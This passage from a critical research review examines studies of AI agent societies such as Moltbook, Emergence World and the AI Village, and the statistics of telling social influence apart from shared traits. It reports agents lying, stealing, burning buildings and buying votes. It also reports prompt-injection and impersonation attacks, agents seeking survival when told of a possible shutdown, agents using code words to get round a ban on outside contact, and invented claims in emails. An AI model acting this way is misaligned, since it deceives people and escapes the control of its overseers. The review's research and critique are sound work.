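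Their evidence that agents respond to rewards is weaker. They took each agent's most upvoted post and checked whether more than half of its posts came afterwards. But an agent whose first post was its most popular would pass this test even if the votes had no effect on it.

### What keywords and votes can show

Zhang and colleagues report that agents spontaneously developed governance, economies and religion within three to five days. They identified these by keyword, counting 99,952 mentions of governance and 19,988 of religion. Such counts show what agents wrote about, but not whether any agent governed another or held a belief. The researchers themselves note that more than half of the posts matched their cryptocurrency keywords only because the list included "molt", which is part of the forum's name.

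An LLM can read the context, but its labels need checking. Feng and colleagues used an LLM to judge whether groups of similar posts followed a recognisable norm. They checked its judgements against the token messages, whose fixed format a simple program can detect, and found almost perfect agreement. These messages are easy to label because they are nearly identical, so the result is weaker evidence that the LLM can recognise a norm in ordinary prose.

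Votes are even less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored on average six times as high as other posts. The four highest-scoring had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, although only 27,269 agents had posted or commented on the forum. The same study describes a post with working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' later data, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes.

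Those four posts account for at least 56% of the attack posts' total score, so the sixfold advantage depends heavily on them. Three of their authors were among four accounts that, according to Li, wrote 32.4% of the comments he analysed, nearly all on one day. When several of these four accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to a coordinated operation.

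Activity is very unequal by other measures too. *MoltGraph* (2026), which follows 11,874 agents for 30 days, reports that the top 1% account for 29% of all engagement. De Marzo and colleagues see similarities with human social media. On Moltbook, as on Reddit, a few posts attract most of the discussion, and interest in a post fades much as earlier research found on Twitter.

This is compatible with the finding that agents rarely converse, because a feed that shows popular posts first could produce such inequality whether its readers are agents or people. The clearest difference they found is in votes. On Moltbook, a discussion with ten times as many comments received about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. They ruled out four explanations and regard the cause as an open question. The lack of a voting step in the checklist may explain why upvotes are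 scarce, but not why they become scarcer relative to comments as discussions grow.

### Scoring teamwork in an archive

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination* measures specialisation, the spread of phrases and teamwork. It sorts the agents into six groups, with 93.5% of them in a single low-activity group. The high separation score (0.91, where 1 is the maximum) mainly reflects the contrast between this group and the other agents, as the study acknowledges.

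To measure how phrases spread, the study treats any sequence of two to five words that appears in posts by at least two agents as a possible cascade. It counts 10,323 cascades, though agents that share a model may write the same phrase without copying it.

Teamwork was rare. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads contained a technical keyword, at least three agents and at least five comments, and lasted at least half an hour. Eleven of these (6.7%) counted as successful. The 164 threads also scored much worse than threads with a single agent, by 0.88 standard deviations. The study warns that agents may have gathered around harder problems, in which case the difference would be weak evidence about the effect of working together.

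The quality score is another reason for caution. Up to 0.7 of its 1.0 points are for code: whether the thread contains any, whether the code includes tests, and whether it is valid Python. Success requires a score of 0.5, but three agents that solved a problem by explaining it in plain English could score at most 0.3, so the study would record a failure.

### Which posts people directed

An operator can tell a Moltbook agent what to post. For a time, outsiders could also post as any agent because the company had left its database open, as Li reports. Some researchers nevertheless assume that nobody was steering the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop.

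Li made the most direct attempt to separate human direction from autonomous posting. He reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular ones. For each account, he divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by its mean. He classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the first group, 54.8% in the second, and the rest in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

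These percentages are hard to trust, because an agent doesn't have to post every time it checks the forum. If it posts with probability s at each regular check, the ratio is √(1 − s), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its checks. An agent that posts with probability 1/8 at each check scores 0.94 without any human involvement, while a plain script that creates tokens on a timer would count as autonomous.

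Zerhoudi and colleagues show that irregular timing can come from a program that works in bursts. Among the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, but typically left less than four minutes between actions. The busiest performed 58,995 actions, half of them within 0.012 seconds of the previous one, which is too fast for a person typing. The researchers counted comments as well as posts, which Li did not, so their finding doesn't directly refute his classification.

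Li does not know the true status of any account, so he uses an outage as a natural experiment. After the database leak, the forum went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the forum came back, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first.

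But the outage could have made them look irregular. For example, an agent that posts exactly every four hours might have eleven intervals between posts, ten of four hours and one of 44 hours because of the outage. Its mean interval would be 7.6 hours and its standard deviation 11.5 hours, giving a ratio of 1.5, well inside the human-influenced range. Unless Li excluded the outage from the calculation, any agent that posted both before and after it would tend to look irregular.

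He also gives two different dates for the start of the offline period, 31 January and 1 February. With either date, the forum should have been offline throughout 2 February, but his data include 101 comments from that day by the four heavy commenters.

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had made the forum famous, such as claims of consciousness and the religion. None began with a clearly autonomous account, but he could classify the first author by timing for only four of the six. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, there is about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that four randomly chosen authors would include no autonomous ones.

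He also notes that all six themes became less common after the outage, and takes the larger declines as signs of human effort. But the phrase "my human", which he attributes to the forum's own suggestions, declined more than talk of consciousness did. He still seems right to warn more broadly that a striking post on Moltbook is weak evidence of what agents do unprompted, since a person could easily have requested it.

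Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they took as a sign that people were running most agents interactively. The pattern could also arise because OpenClaw runs on the operator's own machine, and many people switch their computers off at night.

We know even less about which models the agents ran on. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named a model in their profiles. Of those, 89% named Claude, but agents that mention their model may not be typical. Researchers therefore can't tell whether two agents behave differently because of their models, their instructions or the people running them.

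### How many accounts one operator ran

According to De Marzo and colleagues, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, nearly all of them to exactly one agent, and inferred that there were no bot farms.

The two figures measure different things. Wiz counted the owners of all registered accounts at the time of the leak, most of which never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted X accounts linked to agent profiles over the following weeks. One person can open many X accounts, so one X account per agent doesn't imply one person per agent. Of the X accounts they found, 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description. We would expect this if people had created accounts just to register agents, but people who rarely use X could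 also have left their profiles blank.

Zhang and colleagues looked for agents that shared an operator by searching for identical text, numbered names, accounts active at the same times and accounts that answered their own posts. They found at least one of these signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7%. The true share of agents with a shared operator could be lower, since an independent agent may answer its own post, or higher, since a careful operator would vary the names and the text.

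Hidden operators also make the samples less informative than they look. One set of 141 accounts differed only in the number at the end of the name. If one person set them all up with the same instructions, they are evidence about one operator's choices, not about 141 independent agents. In the largest operation that Zhang and colleagues found, 136 accounts posted the same token message 2,411 times.

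## Worlds that researchers keep running for weeks or months

Unlike researchers who study Moltbook, those who run a persistent world choose the models, write the instructions and log what the agents do, but they script little of what happens.

The designers still strongly influence events. For example, an agent can burn down a library only if someone has built the library and written a tool for arson.

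### What each part of a world makes possible

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where ten agents live for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, from sending messages to setting fire to a building. Many tools work only in one place, so agents have to travel and meet. They do research at the library, for example, and file complaints at the police station. An agent that burns the library stops everyone else from using it for four hours.

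Memory makes lasting friendships and feuds more likely. At every turn, the harness gives the agent its stored memories, summaries of past conversations and a list of its relationships under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions". If an agent fell out with a neighbour on Monday, its prompt still includes that fact on Friday.

Scarcity gives agents a reason to deal with one another. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. It can earn more by describing its achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. Otherwise it has to ask for credits or steal them. A model that mostly waits for instructions would die in this world, even though the same behavior could be harmless in an office.

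The rules for collective decisions determine what kinds of politics can occur. A proposal that passes can amend the town's constitution, add a tool, or create or delete an agent. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal, which was possible because the designers had let agents vote on removals. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own account, calls this a milestone for multi-agent research.

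Voting rules also affect the statistics. A proposal needs seven of ten votes, and the proposer counts as one, so it passes automatically after six more votes in favour. In the town where every agent ran on Claude, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% were in favour. Emergence AI sees this as rubber-stamping. But the agents cast an average of only 5.7 votes per proposal, so voting seems to have usually ended with the sixth vote in favour, before the other three agents had voted. The 98% may therefore overstate how much the agents agreed.

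Finally, a full log lets researchers compare what agents say with what they do. Akkil and colleagues had an LLM look for deception, then checked its findings against the record of credits and votes. In the town with a mixture of models, it flagged 28 statements, of which 12 were confirmed as deceptive, seven were wrongly flagged, and nine could not be checked. Some of the wrongly flagged statements were true accusations of theft or arson. The town run on Grok, xAI's model, produced about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all the towns. Counting only the offers, as Vending-Bench Arena counts collusive emails, would not have shown how few trades could be confirmed.

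### Five towns

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town with the same ten roles, rules and starting credits. Four copies each used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's account, because the paper shows them only in a chart, and the other figures come from the paper.

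| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 12 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini town had nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day. The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and died within seven days.

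The same adjustment matters for deception. In most of the confirmed cases, agents begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The Claude town had the most cases, at 18, but its daily rate of roughly one was about the same as the Grok town's. A false claim sent to five neighbours also counts as five cases. The table omits another 11 flagged actions in the Claude town, where agents had openly set up experiments that involved spreading false claims.

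In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the population developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, from Emergence AI's account, is that the count stopped rising when seven of the agents died. The total is also uncertain. It is given as 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither source explains the difference.

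Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times" but report only one representative run of each, and a single run isn't enough to separate a model's influence from chance events in that run. They say the numbers varied between runs while the overall character of each town stayed the same. This claim is hard to assess because they applied their labels for a town's character loosely. They define collapse as the loss of more than half the agents before the end of the run. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but they use the label only for Grok.

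The models weren't evenly matched either. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because long runs are expensive. "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" refer to small or quick versions, while Claude Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range. The Grok agents also used a version without extended reasoning. The Claude town may have been stable partly because its model was more capable.

All six researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells agent systems. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. The company concludes that neural networks alone can't reliably constrain agents and that developers need formally verified safety systems. This conclusion is convenient for the company, which its chief executive founded to build trustworthy autonomous AI, according to Journal du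 Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the researchers say they have released the prompts and logs, which outsiders can use to check the counts.

### What counted as a crime

Only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson counted as crimes. Failed attempts, threats and lies didn't count, and a punch counted as much as burning down a library. The mixed town had 24 thefts and 55 fires. Its other 158 crimes, two-thirds of the total, appear to be nearly all punches. The Gemini agents' total of 683 crimes therefore gives little idea of how much harm they did.

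The instructions also gave agents reasons to commit these acts. Every agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, but added that physical violence is criminal. It also mentioned theft when explaining how credits work, but warned that stealing is illegal and risky. The arson tool's description included the instruction to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent could easily take this as an invitation to play such a character.

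The prompt went further for some roles. It told the "conflict mediator" to manufacture conflict, treat complacency as the enemy and use physical confrontations, and it told the intelligence specialist to "take what you can". In the Grok town, the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start. The mediator hit back and talked about punching the complacency out. The agents seem to have been following their instructions.

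Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas and to see whether agents would use them. The Claude agents had the same tools and prompts but committed no crimes, so the tools and prompts alone were not enough to cause crime. The comparison suggests that different models respond differently to a prompt that both encourages and forbids violence.

But a high count under identical rules doesn't show that the tendency comes from the model and not the environment, as Akkil and colleagues also claim it does. Gemini agents might have committed few crimes if the prompt hadn't presented punching as a source of influence. The researchers could test the prompt's effect by removing the sentence about punching and running the Grok town again. The original run reached 183 crimes in about four days, so even a short rerun would be informative.

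### The Claude agents in the mixed town

The result most relevant to safety testing concerns two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. Neither committed a crime in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned Kade's home and burned the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from her twice. Akkil and colleagues count three violations by Kade and none by Lovely, although a threat isn't a crime under their definition.

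They call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and writes that Claude agents "adopted" intimidation and theft, which suggests that several did. Only Kade did, and only against the agent that had burned Kade's home. If Kade had taken on its neighbours' norms, we might expect it to steal from others or keep stealing, but these were its only three violations in the 4,122 actions it took in that town.

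It's also possible that Claude agents behave the same way in both towns but rarely face such provocation. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents were about as active, they took about 18,000 actions in total without committing a crime. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions between them, with one criminal episode. That rate would predict about 2.2 episodes in the Claude town, with about an 11% chance of seeing none. The absence of crime there is therefore only weak evidence that Claude agents behave differently in the two towns. It is weaker still because nobody in the Claude town burned anything down, so the agents there didn't face that provocation.

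The Grok agents changed much more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues think a law-abiding majority restrained the Grok agents, but elsewhere in the paper they praise the Claude pair for its scientific work despite a "high-violation majority" in the same town. Two Gemini agents committed 91% of the violations there, so most of the population was fairly law-abiding.

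Grok agents may have been calmer in the mixed town because they had fewer other Grok agents to fight with, rather than because they adopted the majority's norms. Each had two there, compared with nine in the Grok town, where much of the violence was retaliation. This difference would matter if fights escalate mainly when both sides hit back.

In either case, the Grok agents' behaviour in one population poorly predicted their behaviour in another. To learn why, a researcher could keep the three Grok agents and replace their neighbours, first with peaceful agents that ignore punches and then with peaceful agents that punch back.

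### A sequel with staged shocks

Emergence released a second study, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. According to Barkley, it ran seven worlds for 16 days and introduced unexpected events, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When they believed people might shut the experiment down, they looked for ways to survive.

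The second study used stronger models. Gazzetta.gr's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο* lists seven, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but reports eight worlds. The eighth might have been a mixed world like the one in the first study. The Grok world again ended on the fourth day. Its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*. Two early collapses with different versions of Grok are better evidence than one, although both studies came from the same company and probably shared much of their design.

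Staging a shock makes a persistent world more like a constructed test, because the researchers know when the event happened and which claims were false. One of the shocks was a false report that lawmakers were preparing to close the agents' world. To show that the report caused a given reaction, the researchers would still need to compare this world with a similar one that never received the report, because agents that have interacted for a week may already be plotting against one another.

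The sequel's most widely reported result was that agents became hard to understand. Gazzetta.gr reports that 40% to 55% of messages were incomprehensible in the Gemini, GPT and Claude worlds. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while Gemini agents became wordy and full of jargon. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told reporters there was clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent.

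Unfamiliar language is poor evidence of concealment, since colleagues who work together every day also develop shorthand. In another, more troubling case from the sequel, researchers forbade Claude agents from contacting outsiders, and the agents reportedly stopped using the word "contact" and continued in code. This is hard to explain as ordinary shorthand, because the wording changed after the ban and let the banned activity continue.

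### The AI Village

Emergence World starts each run with empty memories, whereas the AI Village has kept the same history going since 1 April 2025. The charity AI Digest runs the Village and gives each agent a computer, internet access, an email account and a group chat. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the agents run for four hours every weekday and usually get a new goal each Monday, such as organising a park cleanup or competing at chess. In some weeks they choose their own goals. Staff typically send one message to start the week and one to four more to steer it.

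The organisers add each leading developer's new models as they come out, so the Village has stronger agents than the first Emergence World. The Village began with four agents and now has more than 15. The staff usually put the best models in one chat room and the older and smaller models in another, to see how the best ones interact without distraction.

Agents largely decide what they remember. After every 40 actions, the harness prompts an agent to write down whatever it wants to keep, and the agent has to shorten its notes when they get too long. An agent can therefore forget that it has a Twitter account and never post again. Its notes can also preserve a mistake. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the failures as software errors, which made it expect more errors. It spent two weeks convinced that it was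 trapped, published a plea for help, and led other agents to doubt their own computers. A test that starts with an empty memory would show the misclicks but not these later effects.

False beliefs also spread through the group. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, and the other agents agreed that it existed. Each of them wasted more than eight hours on it. But sharing information sometimes helped. When agents competed to win computer games, they announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the competition without shared information, the agents stuck with the first game they had tried.

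They also gave a few of the Village's goals to a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the computer scientist Adrian Kosowski asks whether a group can achieve more than one agent that works for longer on the same budget. In the Village in 2025, it seems that the group usually could not, though this is based on only a few informal trials.

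Tekofsky reports that models released in late 2025 were more truthful and persistent than those from early in the year. Some of the evidence compares agents side by side, as in a chess tournament where Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Sonnet 3.7 played eight. Comparisons between spring and winter are less reliable because the Village itself changed. Viewers could write to the agents at first and helped them raise $2,000 for charity, but the organisers later closed the chat. They also removed o3 after it spent months repeating false information, which would have made the group more truthful even if no model had improved.

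The organisers reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. That is about six in 10,000, but the count excludes falsehoods that agents told without first stating an intention to do so. Claude agents, for example, tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the success of a game. Partly because of episodes like this, agents now need staff approval before they contact people who haven't written to them first.

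The Village is one long run rather than a series of repeated experiments. Binksmith says the organisers rarely retire agents because they want to see what culture emerges over a very long time, and whether it changes from one goal to the next. Restarting would erase the memories they want to study. The Village also costs about $10,000 a month, so running twenty copies for a month would cost around $200,000. The copies would share the real internet, so twenty versions of the same agent might email the same charities.

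Each model usually has only one instance with one memory, a drawback that Tekofsky points out. Nobody can tell whether another Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have come to believe that it was trapped. The organisers later added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 with a different harness and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. But both copies ran in the same Village, so the comparison is better evidence about the harness than about how differently the year might have gone.

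AI Digest has published more than a year of transcripts for other researchers to use. Binksmith admits that the staff can report only a fraction of what happens. With the full record, other researchers can count how often agents overstate their success or accept a false claim, instead of relying on the episodes the organisers found interesting.

### Worlds that outsiders can enter

Some persistent worlds let people outside the design team intervene. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 report, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing live agents on an isolated server. The agents had a private chat server, their own email accounts and persistent storage, and they could change their own state. The effects of an attack could therefore outlast the conversation.

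In some failures, agents obeyed someone who falsely claimed to be their owner, gave in to repeated emotional pressure, followed instructions planted in a shared document, or passed on a false emergency message. In others, the model provider silently blocked a legitimate task and the agent returned only an unhelpful error.

The report consists of case studies, and the frequency of such failures would depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried to cause them. One agent refused more than a dozen times before it complied, so it refused over 90% of the requests, but its one persistent attacker still succeeded. For an agent that anyone can message all day, the share of attackers who eventually succeed is probably more relevant than the share of requests refused.

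Cognizant AI Lab opened its simulated world, TerraLingua, to outside agents on 22 July 2026. The lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes a two-dimensional world where agents gather energy, reproduce and die. Agents perceive only what is nearby, so news travels slowly. The texts they write can remain after they die, and later agents can find and extend those texts. In an earlier experiment, an agent near the end of its life left the text "I WAS HERE: Final Mark of being13_child4".

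The lab says that nobody programmed this behaviour. That may be true of the text itself, but the design gives agents a limited lifespan and lets them leave permanent writing. Characters in many stories write farewells in that situation, so a model trained on such stories is likely to do the same. A version in which texts disappear with their writers could show whether agents write farewells only when someone might read them.

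Cognizant, which sells AI services, presents TerraLingua as an answer to people posing as agents on Moltbook. People can't enter TerraLingua as agents, and the lab records every interaction. But since July, anyone has been able to write an agent's name, personality and role, and to add texts to the world. A person could therefore try to start a religion in TerraLingua by describing a prophet and adding a scripture for other agents to find.

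The lab should at least be able to trace both to their source, but it no longer chooses the population. It describes the world as reproducible, and the records may well allow someone to replay what happened. Rerunning the open world from the start would be harder, because the same people would have to add the same agents at the same moments. TerraLingua is now closer to an observational study, though with better records.

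### What the extra weeks add

Long runs can show how small effects accumulate. In the Village, an agent's notes about its misclicks affected its behaviour for weeks. In the Claude town, agents passed about a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity, and had added 32 articles to their constitution by the end. A short test could record a vote but couldn't show how agents live under the rules they made earlier.

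Agents' institutions can also record changes that never happened in their world. In the mixed town, the survivors proposed a new agent called Lux, and the system marked the proposal as implemented. They spent several days preparing a welcome and published a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared in the town.

Akkil and colleagues argue that long runs are necessary, but also that the differences between the towns were visible within the first week and their outcomes essentially fixed by then. If so, an operator could spot trouble early, and the second week would add little. In two of the five towns, the outcome was clear after a week because the agents were already dead. The mixed town was less predictable, since its crime count was still rising steeply at that point and levelled off only around day 11. Kade's thefts came on day 10, so a one-week study would have found no crimes by Claude agents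 in either town.

### Stories without rates

Persistent worlds produce memorable episodes, such as an agent voting for its own removal, but rarely show how common such behaviour is. Emergence World logged 70,489 actions in its five representative runs, and the best-known episodes drew attention because they were striking. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. Kosowski warned against "overinterpreting single runs". He said such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, change and explain what they see.

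The organisers largely accept this. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs of what can happen, and says that another run might have gone quite differently. Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations and make no statistical claims about which model is better. Both teams also release logs for others to analyse.

This is a good reply when one case is enough. The invented contact list shows that a single agent's mistake can mislead a whole group of leading models, so a developer who had assumed otherwise should now test for it. It doesn't show how often this happens.

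Emergence AI also makes broader claims that the reply doesn't cover. It says that agent societies reach tipping points where coordination either emerges fully or collapses, and that creativity is fundamentally at odds with stability, since the Gemini town was both the richest in ideas and the most violent. The company adds that these aren't causal claims about the models, but a "fundamental trade-off" is a general claim, and one town can't establish it. The existing figures don't clearly support it either, since agents in the mixed town published more posts than those in the Gemini town (360 to 281) and committed about half as many crimes.

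## Drawing conclusions when the agents influence one another

When agents share a town or a forum, what happens to one can change the outcomes of others, which statisticians call interference. If one agent burns down the library, for example, none of the others can work there. The usual statistical methods assume there is no interference. That is true of most drug trials, where one patient's pill has no effect on the other patients.

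Interference makes it hard to tell whether agents behave alike because they influenced one another or because each did the same thing independently. It also makes it hard to judge how much evidence a study contains, because eighty agents with a shared history can provide much less evidence than eighty independent tests.

### Eighteen agents, one branch name

In Anthropic's early game-writing experiment, 18 of the 30 agents named their branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". All 30 ran on the same model and had started together. In a human team, we would assume that somebody had suggested the name.

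The agents could have influenced one another here too, because they normally had a shared forum in this experiment. But agents that start together have little time to read one another's posts. An agent that had seen the name in use would also have had reason to join that branch or pick another name, rather than create another branch with the same name.

The agents' shared environment and model are better explanations. All the agents had the same task, and Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that with the same model, context and harness, they act very similarly even when they have many options. If the model picks this name 60% of the time in this situation, about 18 of 30 agents that never communicate will give their branches this name. Running the agents without a forum would test this explanation. Rewording the task would then show how much of the agreement depends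 on the prompt.

Anthropic's writing workshop gives clearer evidence against influence. Several agents, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Agents in different runs can't read one another's work, so the agreement between runs must come from the model or the instructions. A third case is harder to interpret because the agents could talk to one another. When Anthropic asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself, and some may have copied a neighbour's idea.

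When agents behave alike, the right response depends on the cause. If they copy one another, isolating the agent that started the behavior protects the rest. If they all read the same faulty file, someone has to correct the file. If the behavior comes from the model they share, isolating agents won't help, but using a mix of models might.

### What a record of behaviour cannot settle

Social scientists have struggled with this problem for decades. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), a lecture, compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might respond to something else. To tell which, the observer has to know something about optics, because watching for longer doesn't help.

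He had set out the mathematics in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1991), a working paper that became a journal article in 1993. In a simplified version, an agent's expected behaviour y is

y = βȳ + γz

where ȳ is the average behaviour in its group, β is the strength of the group's influence, z is something that affects the agent directly, and γ is the strength of that direct effect. Suppose y is the number of emails an agent sends in a day and z is how strongly its operator encourages it to be sociable. Averaging over the group gives ȳ = γz̄ / (1 − β), where z̄ is the group's average encouragement.

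If every agent in a group has the same instructions, z equals z̄ and each agent sends γz / (1 − β) emails. With z = 10, each agent sends 20 emails whether the agents ignore one another (β = 0, γ = 2) or respond strongly to one another (β = 0.5, γ = 1). The two cases give the same number of emails for every other value of z as well, so no amount of data from such groups can distinguish them.

A researcher who controls the instructions can avoid this problem by encouraging two of ten agents in one group and eight of ten in another. If the agents ignore one another, those without encouragement send no emails in either group. If β is 0.5, they send two a day in the first group and eight in the second. The number of encouraged agents has to differ between groups. If it were five in every group, the other agents would send five emails a day everywhere, and we couldn't tell whether that was influence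 or their normal habit.

This assumes that the researcher knows who belongs to which group. Manski also proved that a researcher who doesn't know this can't work it out from behaviour alone. That is a serious obstacle on an open forum, because an archive of posts and comments shows what agents wrote but not everything they read.

Knowing who is linked to whom does not solve the problem either. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate this in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian. They may have become friends because they both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because they both like roller coasters, in which case an unrecorded taste for thrills could explain both the friendship and the jumps. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing.

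The unrecorded taste for thrills causes the most trouble. It is an example of latent homophily, in which a hidden trait affects both who forms a link with whom and how they behave. Shalizi and Thomas proved that when latent homophily is present, researchers cannot use observational data to distinguish it from influence without strong further assumptions.

For agents, the hidden trait could be the model they run on. Suppose half the agents on a forum run on a model that mentions consciousness on 60% of days, and the other half on a model that mentions it on 10% of days. No agent influences any other, but 90% of links connect agents with the same model. If an agent's contact mentioned consciousness yesterday, the agent has a 49% chance of mentioning it today. If the contact didn't, the chance is 27%. An observer who doesn't know which model each agent runs on might easily conclude that the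 topic is spreading from agent to agent.

Accounting for what the agent itself did yesterday narrows the gap but does not close it. Among agents that also mentioned consciousness yesterday, the chances are 58% and 48%.

Another test for influence uses links that go only one way, but it can give a positive result when there is no influence. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, so Joey's past behaviour should predict Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's. Shalizi and Thomas found this asymmetry in a simulated network with no influence. It can appear when the people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them. The same problem could arise on Moltbook, where nearly all links go one way, because the accounts that attract comments may run on different models or have different operators from the accounts that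 write them.

Researchers can also mistake social influence for the effect of a trait. If a behaviour spreads between friends, and friends tend to be alike, a trait can predict the behaviour without having any effect on it. Suppose agents that run on one model often discuss religion. The model may make them more likely to do so, or the topic may have spread among them because they mostly talk to one another.

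A shared environment creates a similar problem even if the links are random. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, and describes both it and homophily as nearly ubiquitous in studies of social networks. The checklist that every Moltbook agent downloads is an obvious source of such confounding.

Better records of agents' traits would help researchers measure influence. Shalizi and Thomas show that this is possible if the recorded traits capture every part of the hidden trait that affects behaviour, or every part that affects who links to whom. Collecting such data on people is very expensive, but an agent's model and instructions already exist as text, so a platform could ask for them at registration. Some operators would refuse or lie, but even a partial record would be a large improvement on an archive in which 1.5%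 of agents name their model.

### Shuffles, accidents and experiments

The easiest check is to shuffle the data and see whether the pattern disappears. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) used several shuffles in a study of 42 Moltbook communities over 18 weeks. Posts whose meaning was close to the community's average tended to receive more votes, with a coefficient of 0.28. Shuffling the votes within each community reduced the coefficient to 0.0008.

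The shuffle rules out chance as the explanation for the connection between votes and wording, but it can't identify the cause because it breaks the connection whatever produced it. Agents may reward conformity, or well-written posts may be both more typical and more popular. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is mostly correlational.

Li, Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some communities became more uniform. Posts became significantly more similar to one another in 12 of the 42 communities and significantly less similar in eight. If agents were gradually learning the local style, long-standing members should have grown more alike. The researchers therefore looked at agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks, and found no significant convergence among them in any community that had converged overall. Newcomers' posts, however, resembled their community's from the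 start. The similarity between an agent's first post and its community averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen different community.

Li, Han and colleagues found that agents' posts match their communities from the start and don't move closer over time. They conclude that agents mostly sort themselves into suitable communities and don't adapt to them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* had reached a similar conclusion, which it calls "interaction without influence". But an LLM can adapt immediately to whatever is in its prompt, so an agent that reads a community's recent posts before writing its own could produce the same pattern by adapting.

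A newcomer's first post would also fit its community if the agent wrote about the community's subject. Agents' public profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in fit, but profiles are a poor substitute for the operator's full instructions, which the archive does not contain. Comparing an agent's first post in a community with what it had written elsewhere just before would be a better test of whether it arrived with the community's style.

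The study also reports that conforming agents stayed longer, which would make a community more uniform even if no agent adapted. The difference is small, about two days (3.69 weeks against 3.40).

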